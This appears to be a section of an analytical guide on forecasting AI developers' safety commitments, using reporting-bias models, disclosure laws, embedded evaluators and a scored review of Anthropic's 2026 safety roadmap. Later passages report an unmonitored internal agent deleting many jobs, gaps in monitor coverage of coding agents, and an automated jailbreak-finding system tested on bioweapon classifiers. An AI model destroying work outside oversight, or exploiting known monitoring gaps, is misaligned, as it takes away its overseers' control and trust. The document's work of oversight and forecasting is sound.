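The team that owns a schedule may still know far more about the project than anyone else. GAO acknowledged that CIOs could have had information it hadn't seen. In the 13 cases where the CIO rated the project as riskier than GAO did, some of that information was about the team rather than the recorded risks. A Commerce Department official said one project had been so opaque that it was hard to tell whether it had reached a milestone, and that the department had considered rating it red. GAO rated it green based on the project's cost and schedule figures and a low overall level of recorded risk, which didn't include the department's concerns.

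The two-stage example gives a rule for when a biased report is better than none. Compare a reader who ignores claims about stage one and always says 64% with a reader who believes them, saying 78% after a claim and 44% otherwise. Measure each reader's mistake by the squared distance from the estimate she would make if she knew the true stage. With s for the share of developers that have finished stage one, f for the false-claim rate and D for the gap between 78% and 44%, the average mistakes are:

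ignoring the claims: s × (1 − s) × D²

believing the claims: (1 − s) × f × D²

Believing the developer is better than ignoring it whenever f is less than s. At month 6, s is 60%, so believing is better even if the developer makes false claims half the time. At the lower completion rate, s is 44%, and ignoring the same developer is better. A reader who corrects for the bias, moving her estimate to 69% after a claim, does better than she would by either believing or ignoring it, whenever f is below 100%. But she needs a reasonable estimate of f. Outsiders often know little about the completion rate too, which is another reason not to discard the owner's report.

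The team that owns a schedule has a larger advantage in reporting finished work than in making predictions, which are prone to the planning fallacy. A team usually knows whether it has installed a monitoring system, but *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) found that people's plans for completing a task normally resemble best-case scenarios. A forecaster can therefore accept, with some discount, the developer's account of which stage it has reached, and use a reference class to estimate the remaining time. If the developer says it will be late, the forecaster should probably believe it and expect a longer delay than the developer predicts.

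## How deadlines, penalties and outside checks change what a report is worth

So far, we have treated a developer's reporting rule as a fixed number, such as a 50% chance of claiming that an unfinished stage is finished. But a company chooses what to report, and its choice depends on what its audience can do about bad news. Economists have studied this choice with models of startups and contractors that report to whoever pays them. Some of the models' assumptions don't fit AI companies, but the models help explain which reports a reader should expect.

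### Good news first, bad news if necessary

*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup whose project has two stages and a constant completion rate, as in the two-stage example. An investor pays for the work month by month, can stop for good at any time, and profits only if the startup finishes by a final deadline. The startup wants the funding to continue for as long as possible. Before work begins, when neither side knows how the project will go, the startup commits to a rule for what it will reveal and when.

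The startup's best rule depends on how attractive the project looks to the investor, which Senkov measures with a ratio:

κ = c / (vλ)

Here c is the monthly cost, v is the value of the finished project and λ is the completion rate, so κ is the cost of an average stage as a share of the project's value. The table applies Senkov's formulas to the two-stage example, with v set to 100.

| Monthly cost | What the startup promises to reveal |
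|---|---|
| Up to 3.7 | Nothing, because the investor will pay for all twelve months anyway |
| 3.7 to 11.4 | Only that it has finished the project, usually after a delay |
| 11.4 to 12.2 | That it has finished the project, immediately, and whether it has finished stage one by an interim deadline |
| Above 12.2 | Nothing, because the investor wouldn't pay even if it could watch the work |

At a monthly cost of 5, an investor that hears nothing will stop paying after 10.2 months. The startup can keep the investor paying by promising to say, from month 11.7, whether it has finished, because the investor then expects to learn when it can safely stop. The startup does not promise to report bad news, since an investor that learned stage one was unfinished might stop early.

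At a cost above 11.4, that promise is too weak to get the investor to start, so the startup adds the interim deadline and sets it as late as the investor will accept. A startup with a less attractive project has to reveal more, and sooner. At a cost of 11.5, the startup chooses month 11.2, while the investor would prefer month 4.4. At a cost of 12, the startup chooses month 3.8, while the investor would prefer month 1.7.

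The meaning of a startup's silence depends on when it would report completion. If it reveals only completion, and only from month 11.7, silence at month 6 leaves the chance of meeting the deadline at its initial 80%, because the startup would have been silent even if it had already finished. If it reveals completion immediately, silence at month 6 means the project is unfinished, and the estimate falls to 64%. An interim deadline at month 6 would then move the estimate to 78% if the startup met it or 44% if it missed it, assuming the work continued.

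### A claim that starts a clock

In Senkov's model, the startup can withhold news but can't lie, because Senkov assumes that the legal consequences of faking evidence are prohibitive. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a contractor that can lie. The funder sees when the whole project is finished, but must rely on the contractor's report to know whether the first stage is. The contractor can also secretly pocket the money instead of working. As evidence that lying is a realistic worry, Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports.

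A single final deadline works badly here. In the two-stage example, with one month left, a contractor that has finished stage one still has a 22% chance of finishing the project. One that hasn't has less than a 3% chance, so it may as well stop working and take the last month's money. The funder could threaten to cancel the project earlier if the contractor hasn't reported finishing stage one, but then the contractor would report it whether or not it was true.

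Green and Taylor's solution is to put a contractor at a disadvantage if it claims progress it hasn't made. At an agreed date, the funder asks whether stage one is finished. If the contractor says yes, it gets a short, hard deadline for the rest of the project. If it says no, it goes on probation. The funder may then cancel the project at random at any moment until the contractor reports progress and gets the same short deadline.

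In their contract, the average time to cancellation on probation equals the length of the hard deadline. Suppose both are three months. If the contractor works throughout, its chances of finishing the project are:

| True state when the funder asks | If it says yes | If it says no |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one finished | 53% | 43% |
| Stage one unfinished | 17% | 23% |

Each kind of contractor has a better chance if it tells the truth. (The 43% assumes the contractor never corrects its answer.) A contractor that only wants to take the money without doing the work also gains nothing by lying, because it can expect three months of funding whatever it says. The full contract also sets the rewards for finishing. The funder never verifies the first stage, but the answer is still informative because a contractor that falsely said yes would have too little time left.

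The funder has to be willing to cancel, though. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2021) consider a contractor that reports setbacks nobody else can see. When a setback comes late, a funder that hasn't committed in advance to cancelling at random will always prefer to extend the project, so its best response is to allow more time from the start. They also find that long overruns happen even under the best possible contract, so a slip isn't proof of bad management.

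In *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020), the employer rather than the worker knows how hard a task is, and wants the worker to finish it. The employer first makes the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, the employer says so only after the worker has done enough to bring the end within reach. The worker then finishes a task he would not have started if he had known. A company's managers could time news to their own staff in this way, and outsiders who rely on the same public dates would learn of a delay as late as the staff do, possibly long after the managers knew.

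### What the public can't do

The public has no contract with an AI developer and can't stop its funding. In Senkov's model, the public is like the investor who pays for all twelve months regardless, and the startup promises that investor nothing. Developers still publish progress reports, so they must have other reasons, such as the law, their reputations, or customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere. Knowing which audience a report was written for helps a reader guess what it leaves out.

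Senkov's startup also can't change its reporting rule once work begins. An AI developer can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, so a promise in that policy to report bad news is weaker evidence than the same promise in a contract. Senkov's assumption that neither side knows at the start how the work will go is more realistic, at least for new kinds of safety research.

Green and Taylor's contract works only if everyone can see whether the contractor finished the project. Outsiders rarely can when the project is an internal safeguard, so a developer could falsely claim to have finished when the hard deadline came.

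A large customer or the company's own board is closer to Green and Taylor's funder. It could agree with the company in advance that an outside test is due within three months of any claim that the first stage is finished, with a stated consequence if the system isn't ready. A forecaster can't impose such terms, but she can give more weight to a claim that the company has tied to a near, checkable date. Falsely writing "stage one is finished, and an outside group will publish its test results by month 9" is riskier for the company than falsely writing "stage one is finished".

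### Fines for false statements

Three laws punish some false statements about AI safety.

| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; for large developers, also about whether they follow their own frameworks | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
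| New York's RAISE Act | False statements by large developers in the reporting it requires | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied when the European Commission requests it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

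No regulator appears to have fined an AI developer for a false safety statement under any of these laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The American fines are small for the companies they cover. SB 53's large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of their revenue. If the state had a 10% chance of proving a claim false, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be at least 15 times as large, but it applies to what the company tells the Commission, not to blog posts. Embarrassment and lost business may deter companies more than any of these fines.

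SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it can reduce bias but not honest error. In the earlier example with a 50% rate of false claims, honest mistakes alone produced a rate of 20%. If the law stopped every deliberate falsehood, a claim at month 6 would raise the chance of meeting the deadline from 64% to 74%. To reduce the rate below 20%, someone has to find the honest mistakes.

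Fear of liability could also make companies say less. Suppose a team that believes it has finished stage one is allowed by its lawyers to announce this only half the time. A claim still raises the estimate to 74%, but silence now lowers it only to 59%, compared with 44% if such teams always spoke up. A cautious company can also avoid the risk of liability by publishing no schedule, which SB 53 allows.

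### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside check can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Suppose that the developer in the two-stage example makes false claims half the time, but an inspector examines each claim before publication and stops four in five of the false ones. The rate of published false claims falls from 50% to 10%:

0.50 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.10

The chance that a published claim is true is then:

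0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.94

The chance of meeting the deadline, given the claim, is:

(0.94 × 0.777) + (0.06 × 0.442) = 0.76

Without the inspector, the same claim would raise the estimate only to 69%. At the lower completion rate, the estimate after a claim is 51% with the inspector and 41% without. The threat of inspection could produce the same result if it stopped the developer from making most of the false claims.

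In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes a three-tier system in which METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

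| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | Without approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to staff who work on risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
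| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | An agreed scope for each | Independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. Such a statement would help a forecaster tell whether a redaction protects security or hides bad news. METR did something similar in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

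METR's earlier work also shows how much an evaluator can see that the public can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The update covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR published both the original review and the update, so readers could see how its assessment had changed.

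None of these outside checks was designed to check schedules. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, which might cover a late safeguard if METR chose to look into it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessments" to mean evaluations of frontier models. Such evaluations can show that a released model is dangerous, but not whether a promised security project is half finished.

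Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR group to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and says that something will go unreviewed.

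Suppose the inspector in the two-stage example has time to check only a third of the claims. If readers don't know which ones were checked, a claim raises the estimate to 71%, barely above the 69% without any inspector. If the inspector publishes a list of what it checked, a confirmed claim raises the estimate to 76% and an unchecked one raises it to 69%. A small inspection team can therefore be quite useful, provided readers know which claims it examined.

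### When auditing makes reports worse

Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) found in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* that people sometimes report less honestly when someone is checking, contrary to what all this assumes. They interviewed 95 people, in 118 interviews, about nine computing projects in one US state government. An oversight board reviewed monthly reports on every project and could cut off a project's funding, which is more power than the public has over any AI developer. The researchers nevertheless found misreporting on eight of the nine projects.

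The managers rarely lied outright. One team reported a project as complete although about $150,000 of the work remained, and moved that work into "phase 2" and "phase 3", which were too small for the board to oversee. Another released numbered versions on schedule but quietly removed features from them. A third included a training plan that couldn't meet its deadline, and left the auditors to work that out.

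Many managers thought the board's questions were unfair or useless, so they told it as little as possible. The auditors took this as a sign of incompetence or deception and asked more questions, which made the managers more defensive. In one meeting, auditors asked a project manager if he had a schedule for which counties would get a new system next. His team had a plan, but it lacked exact dates and he distrusted the auditors, so he said no. The head of his agency soon complained that the project had no schedule.

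This is good evidence that scrutiny can backfire, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Keil and colleagues had no comparison group of unaudited projects, and managers who have misreported have a reason to blame the auditors. The team that invented "phase 2" had faced little scrutiny. On another project, managers improved their reports after the auditors threatened them with an external audit. The board also questioned managers in public meetings, which many of them found humiliating, whereas METR's staff will presumably ask most of their questions in private.

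On the one project without misreporting, the staff had met the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain. Evaluators who work in a company's offices have more chances to reach such agreements with staff. But they may also become too friendly with the people they are checking, and Keil and colleagues warn that serious misreporting could then go unchallenged.

### What makes a check informative

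According to Infobae, Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely the evaluator is to find a problem. Suppose an evaluator always confirms a stage that is truly finished. If it also wrongly confirms 20% of unfinished stages, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.20, or 5. If it wrongly confirms 90% of them, the ratio is 1.1, and the estimate in the two-stage example rises only from 69% to 70%. An evaluator that has publicly disagreed with a company at least once has shown that it is able to do so, which makes its approval stronger evidence.

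An outside auditor should also check the commitment as the company originally worded it. An auditor who asked only whether "phase 1" was complete would have approved the project whose managers had moved the unfinished work elsewhere. The best way to check a safeguard is to test the system itself.

The evaluator has to decide how much to tell the company in advance. The state's auditors kept a list of more than 100 checks secret because they feared that agencies would tailor their reports to it. Keil and colleagues suggest instead that both sides reveal their methods to rebuild trust. An evaluator of AI companies could combine the two approaches by publishing its criteria beforehand and choosing at random which claims to examine and when.

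Publication delays matter more for a forecast than for a general assessment of risk. Suppose an assessor finds at month 6 that stage one is unfinished, but the company asks it to wait three months before publishing. A reader at month 9 who knows only that the whole commitment is unfinished would put the chance of meeting the deadline at 42%. The month 6 finding would lower this to 33%, while the same finding made at month 9 would lower it to 17%. An assessor that has to wait could publish the inspection date with the result, or repeat the inspection just before publication.

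## Anthropic's safety roadmap from February to October 2026, worked through

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good public record for testing these methods because it pairs written goals with dates and outcomes. Anthropic introduced the roadmap in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. By October 19, it had closed seven of the first goals.

Anthropic grades itself on these goals. A forecaster can score them more easily than the old pause promise, which had no date. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that Anthropic replaced the one line that could have prevented a release with one that merely documents it. That is a fair complaint about how far the roadmap restrains the company.

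The roadmap's role as a "forcing function" affects which goals Anthropic publishes. In May it decided not to publish another goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is still moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The lack of a public goal is therefore only weak evidence that a company isn't working on something. The public roadmap also has redactions, so any goals that appear only in the full version are missing from the count.

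Anthropic makes its old wording easy to find in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of closed goals that includes earlier versions. Readers still benefit from keeping their own copies and comparing them. The roadmap Anthropic published in May gave the deadline for a security study as September 15, a typo for September 30 that the company corrected on July 29. Someone who had copied only the wrong date would have wrongly recorded a two-week delay.

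### The seven closed goals

The archive has five headings, but the one for "moonshot" security research covers three goals, one for choosing the projects and one for each of the two projects chosen.

| Goal | Original deadline | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects and set further goals for each | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done by April 2 |
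| Write an internal report on data retention, then publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that there won't be one | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Report finished on March 29; on May 5 the company announced that it would set no new goal |
| Study an extremely secure research environment: list the components and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | None given | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" by September 30 |
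| Develop and share ambitious policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | None given | None | On July 8 the company said its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Build a prototype that can show which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | New name, "inference verification" | Achieved by September 30 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public account of how it wants its models to behave | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Clearer rule on when to update the public text | Retired on October 19, with parts done |
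| Build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matches the bug bounty participants | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Done on October 6 |

The jailbreak goal produced the most impressive result. A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for finding them. The company built an automated system to find jailbreaks and tested it on the same 8 questions it had given bounty hunters, against 3 generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months.

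The test was a little narrower than the goal. Anthropic had promised a method focused on chemical and biological weapons, but it reported results only for biological ones. It also compared its system with the best submission on each question, while the goal was to match the participants' collective ability. A large group might find many different jailbreaks, even if none is the best. Anthropic judges that its findings are more substantial in aggregate and plans to publish a longer account. Bounty hunters also may not be the strongest competition. In August, thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

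Anthropic postponed the security study ten days before it was due, to put the resources into a broader set of security improvements. It also said it had come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security controls that were supposed to accompany them.

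The missing physical controls matter less than they might seem to, because they were part of the description of the eventual prototype, and the work due in May was only an inventory and a preliminary analysis. Anthropic says it made the inventory and describes some work on costs and lead times. The main failure was therefore the delay, since the study took 181 days instead of the planned 43.

Anthropic reports that it finished on exactly the revised date, so this case also goes against the earlier advice to expect a longer delay than a developer predicts when it is running late.

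The alignment goal had several parts. Anthropic says it kept the Constitution public and up to date, and that it made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of its alignment assessments. But it tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed.

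Stopping a redundant check may well have been sensible, but the original goal called for a systematic process, and Anthropic announced its retirement 18 days after the deadline. The October roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the things Anthropic expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate large research teams.

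### Coding the outcomes twice

Anthropic counts six of its seven goals as met. Under a strict reading, a goal is met only if the company completed the original scope by the original deadline and there is evidence that the work was on time.

| Goal | Company's reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Begin security projects | Met | Not confirmed as on time: "by April 2" is a day after the deadline |
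| Data-retention report | Met | Met |
| Security study | Met | Late by 138 days |
| Policy proposals | Met | Not confirmed as on time: the company declared success a week after the deadline |
| Inference prototype | Met | Met |
| Claude's Constitution | Retired | Retired |
| Finding jailbreaks | Met | Met |
| Total | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

With a uniform prior, the Beta formula gives:

company's reading: (1 + 6)/(1 + 1 + 7) = 78%

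strict reading: (1 + 3)/(1 + 1 + 7) = 44%

Three is close to the lowest defensible count. Anthropic may have begun its security projects on April 1 and mentioned them a day later. Whether it met the policy goal on time depends on when it published the framework, and neither the roadmap nor the archive gives that date. If both goals were met on time, the strict count rises to five and the estimate to 67%. If neither is counted and a reader also rejects the jailbreak result because it left out chemical weapons, the count falls to two and the estimate to 33%.

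The statistical choices change the estimates much less than the choice between the company's reading and the strict one, which give estimates 33 percentage points apart. Replacing the uniform prior with one based on the emissions targets from the earlier section, weighted as two pledges, gives 80% and 47%. Counting the archive's five headings instead of seven goals gives 71% and 43%. The original estimates are also very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 47–97% for the company's reading and 16–76% for the strict one.

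The two readings differ only on choosing projects, studying a secure environment and publishing policy proposals, and in each case the difference is mainly about timing. Of the three goals that required the company to build something or run a continuing process, two were met under both readings, which gives an estimate of 60%. A reader who cares whether such work gets done, and doesn't mind a short delay, can give more weight to the company's reading.

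Both estimates may be slightly too high because they count the jailbreak goal, which Anthropic closed nearly three months early, but not two other goals with the same deadline that are still open. Leaving out the jailbreak goal until the other two are due lowers the estimates to 75% and 38%.

### Anthropic's evidence against itself

Nearly everything in the strict reading comes from Anthropic's own pages. If it had published only the three clear successes, the same formula would give:

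(1 + 3)/(1 + 1 + 3) = 80%

A developer that publishes no goals has no recorded misses, so comparing companies by the number of misses they admit would favour the most secretive ones.

The Risk Reports have the same effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap. The company also said that similar problems had become more likely. thezvi considers the August report's disclosures modestly good news if they are representative of Anthropic's problems, but bad news if the company is holding back something worse.

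The Risk Reports are also where Anthropic has promised to review the roadmap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, when there was nothing to review yet. The August edition covers the period up to July 15. Four of the seven goals closed after that date, so the next edition will be the first that can review them together. If Anthropic keeps to its interval of three to six months, it will publish that edition by mid-February 2027.

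Outside reviewers have examined other parts of these reports. METR found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, an error that a reader of the summary alone couldn't have noticed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Neither review audited the roadmap, so the outcomes in the table are still Anthropic's own account.

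### Estimating the goals that are still open

On October 19, five goals were open. Anthropic had promised:

- by December 15, 2026, a policy proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators embedded in AI companies;
- by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products;
- by January 1, 2027, progress toward "eyes on everything", meaning comprehensive records of its critical AI development and AI systems that analyse them;
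- by January 15, 2027, a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why it decided against one;
- by July 1, 2027, a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

The estimates below are for a reader on that date. They include judgements about likelihood ratios that other readers could reasonably dispute. For each goal, the higher number is the chance that Anthropic will count it as met, and the lower number is the chance that it will be met on the strict reading.

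**The evaluator proposal.** In the Seoul record, the prior for a promise to publish a new document was 80% or 47%, depending on the reference class. Anthropic already had relevant experience when it set this goal. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company was working with three evaluators and talking to others. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made embedded evaluators the first step of a plan to slow AI progress.

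This evidence might be twice as likely if the proposal is going to be on time as if it isn't. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises odds of 4:1 to 8:1 (89%), and odds of about 0.89:1 to 1.77:1 (64%). A higher ratio would be hard to justify, because disputes over what evaluators may publish could also delay a proposal about their independence.

**The proposal on pace.** Anthropic can meet this goal by explaining why it has no proposal. Suppose that it would publish such an explanation on time in half the cases where it had no proposal ready. Then:

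0.80 + (0.20 × 0.50) = 90%

0.47 + (0.53 × 0.50) = 74%

Anthropic met a similar either-or promise after its data-retention report by announcing that it would set no new goal. But for a policymaker who needs the proposal itself, the relevant figures are 80% and 47%.

The priors for the two goals due January 1 are the 78% and 44% from the closed goals. Both goals appear to date from February 19, so 242 of their 316 days would have passed by October 19. If the completion rate in the two-stage model is set to match each prior, the estimates fall from 78% to 38% and from 44% to 18% only because the goals are still unfinished.

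That fall is too steep for this company. Of the six goals that Anthropic counts as met, it reported finishing five within about a week of the deadline then in force and the sixth, the jailbreak goal, much earlier. The model assumes a constant completion rate, so it can't capture this bunching around deadlines, which is plausible when a deadline is meant to make people hurry.

A simple correction uses this record. About five in six goals that will be met are still unfinished ten weeks before the deadline, compared with all those that won't be. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5/6:

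company's reading: 3.5 × 5/6 = 2.9, or 74%

strict reading: 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67, or 40%

There is little reason to adjust the estimate for the attack investigations further. The roadmap's log doesn't mention this goal, but that is weak evidence of a problem, because only one of the log's twelve entries, the May postponement, describes how unfinished work is going.

There is more evidence about "eyes on everything". In February, an AI supervisor reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts a week. By August, according to ai.rud.is, one monitor covered 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once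 on the most-used internal platform, and that a monitor screened every action before it took effect.

These figures suggest progress, though they measure different things and don't form a single series. The monitor that covered 25% of the coding agents' consequential actions sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. In one incident, unmonitored agents were working on a cluster with very sensitive resources when one deleted many jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

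This goal calls for comprehensive records. If such gaps in August are half as likely for a company that will meet the strict definition as for one that won't, the strict estimate falls from 40% to 25%. The estimate under the company's reading can stay at 74%, because in the goal's title the company commits only to "moving toward" that state.

The **security improvements** goal has many parts, like the Better Chicken Commitment, which had a prior of 6%. Replacing the uniform prior with that 6% prior, weighted as two pledges, lowers the starting estimates from 78% to 68% and from 44% to 35%.

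The later news is mixed. Anthropic moved resources to this work in May, but in October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. These additions could make the company look late on work it had not originally promised, or help it reach a "strong majority" if they are easy, so a forecaster should score the original list separately. Without a public count of completed items, she has little reason to change her estimates of 68% and 35%.

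| Open goal | Due | Prior, company's reading / strict | Main adjustment | Estimate, company's reading / strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator proposal | December 15, 2026 | 80% / 47% | Related work already under way | 89% / 64% |
| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | 78% / 44% | Unfinished ten weeks before the deadline | 74% / 40% |
| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | 78% / 44% | The same, plus gaps in monitoring for the strict reading | 74% / 25% |
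| Proposal on pace, or an explanation | January 15, 2027 | 80% / 47% | An explanation also counts | 90% / 74% |
| Security improvements | July 1, 2027 | 68% / 35% | None; news points both ways | 68% / 35% |

The judging date should be at least three weeks after each deadline. Anthropic reported on its April goals one day after they were due, on its July goal a week after, and on its September 30 goals 19 days after. A reader who found no update on January 2 would learn little about the goals due the day before.

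### Scoring the estimates

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a standard way to score probability forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the company meets the goal and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster averages her scores, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that over many events would have done better by saying 50% every time.

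The closed goals show how much the score depends on how the outcomes are coded. The first three rows of this table apply one probability to all seven goals. The last row starts from a uniform prior and updates it with the Beta formula, using only outcomes that were already public.

| Forecast | Score under the company's reading | Score under the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
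| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 47% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Beta formula, updated over time | 0.19 | 0.27 |

An 80% forecast scores best by a wide margin under the company's reading and worst under the strict one. The Beta formula beats a constant 50% forecast under the company's reading and does slightly worse under the strict one, partly because its estimates had fallen before two clear successes in October. These scores are a demonstration in hindsight, since nobody published the forecasts in February. The open goals are a fairer test, if forecasters score each estimate against the definition it was made for.

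Anthropic gave its confidence levels in words rather than probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. But if the levels were informative, Anthropic should have met a larger share of its high-confidence goals than of its lower-confidence ones. Checking this requires splitting up the alignment goal, because Anthropic gave its parts different confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Done | Not fully done |
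|---|---|---|
| High | Beginning security projects; data-retention report | Alignment assessments apart from interpretability, because the tests on misaligned models fell short |
| Moderate | Finding jailbreaks; the use of interpretability | Keeping the Constitution current and checking training data against it, because the routine checks stopped |

Two out of three items at each confidence level were on time, even if the security projects count as on time. This suggests that a "highly confident" label shouldn't yet raise a reader's estimate by much. The labels may still be useful, because moving one item would change how the levels rank.

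Nor can seven outcomes show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the events to which she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If the true chance were 80% for each independent goal, a company would meet six or seven of them 58% of the time. If it were only 60%, the company would still do so 16% of the time. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take:

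1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.10² = 61 goals

At seven goals every eight months, Anthropic would need nearly six years to produce that many, and the forecaster would have to give every one an 80% chance. The number of goals needed is probably higher, because goals at one company aren't independent. The security study, for example, slipped because its resources went to another security goal. A forecaster could learn faster by including other developers, if they published comparable goals.

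Forecasting platforms could pool such questions, but they seem to have very little track record on safety commitments. Only two of the earlier questions on OpenAI's Superalignment pledge have settled, and two questions about the same project are not enough to judge calibration. A fair score would also need to use the probabilities from a date chosen in advance, since reaching 1% the day before a question settles shows little forecasting skill.

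The evaluator proposal would make a much clearer question, because anyone could check the answer: "Will Anthropic publish, by December 15, 2026, a proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence?" A second question could be whether Anthropic will declare the goal complete by January 15. Forecasters could then estimate separately how likely Anthropic is to do the work on time and how likely it is to say it has succeeded.
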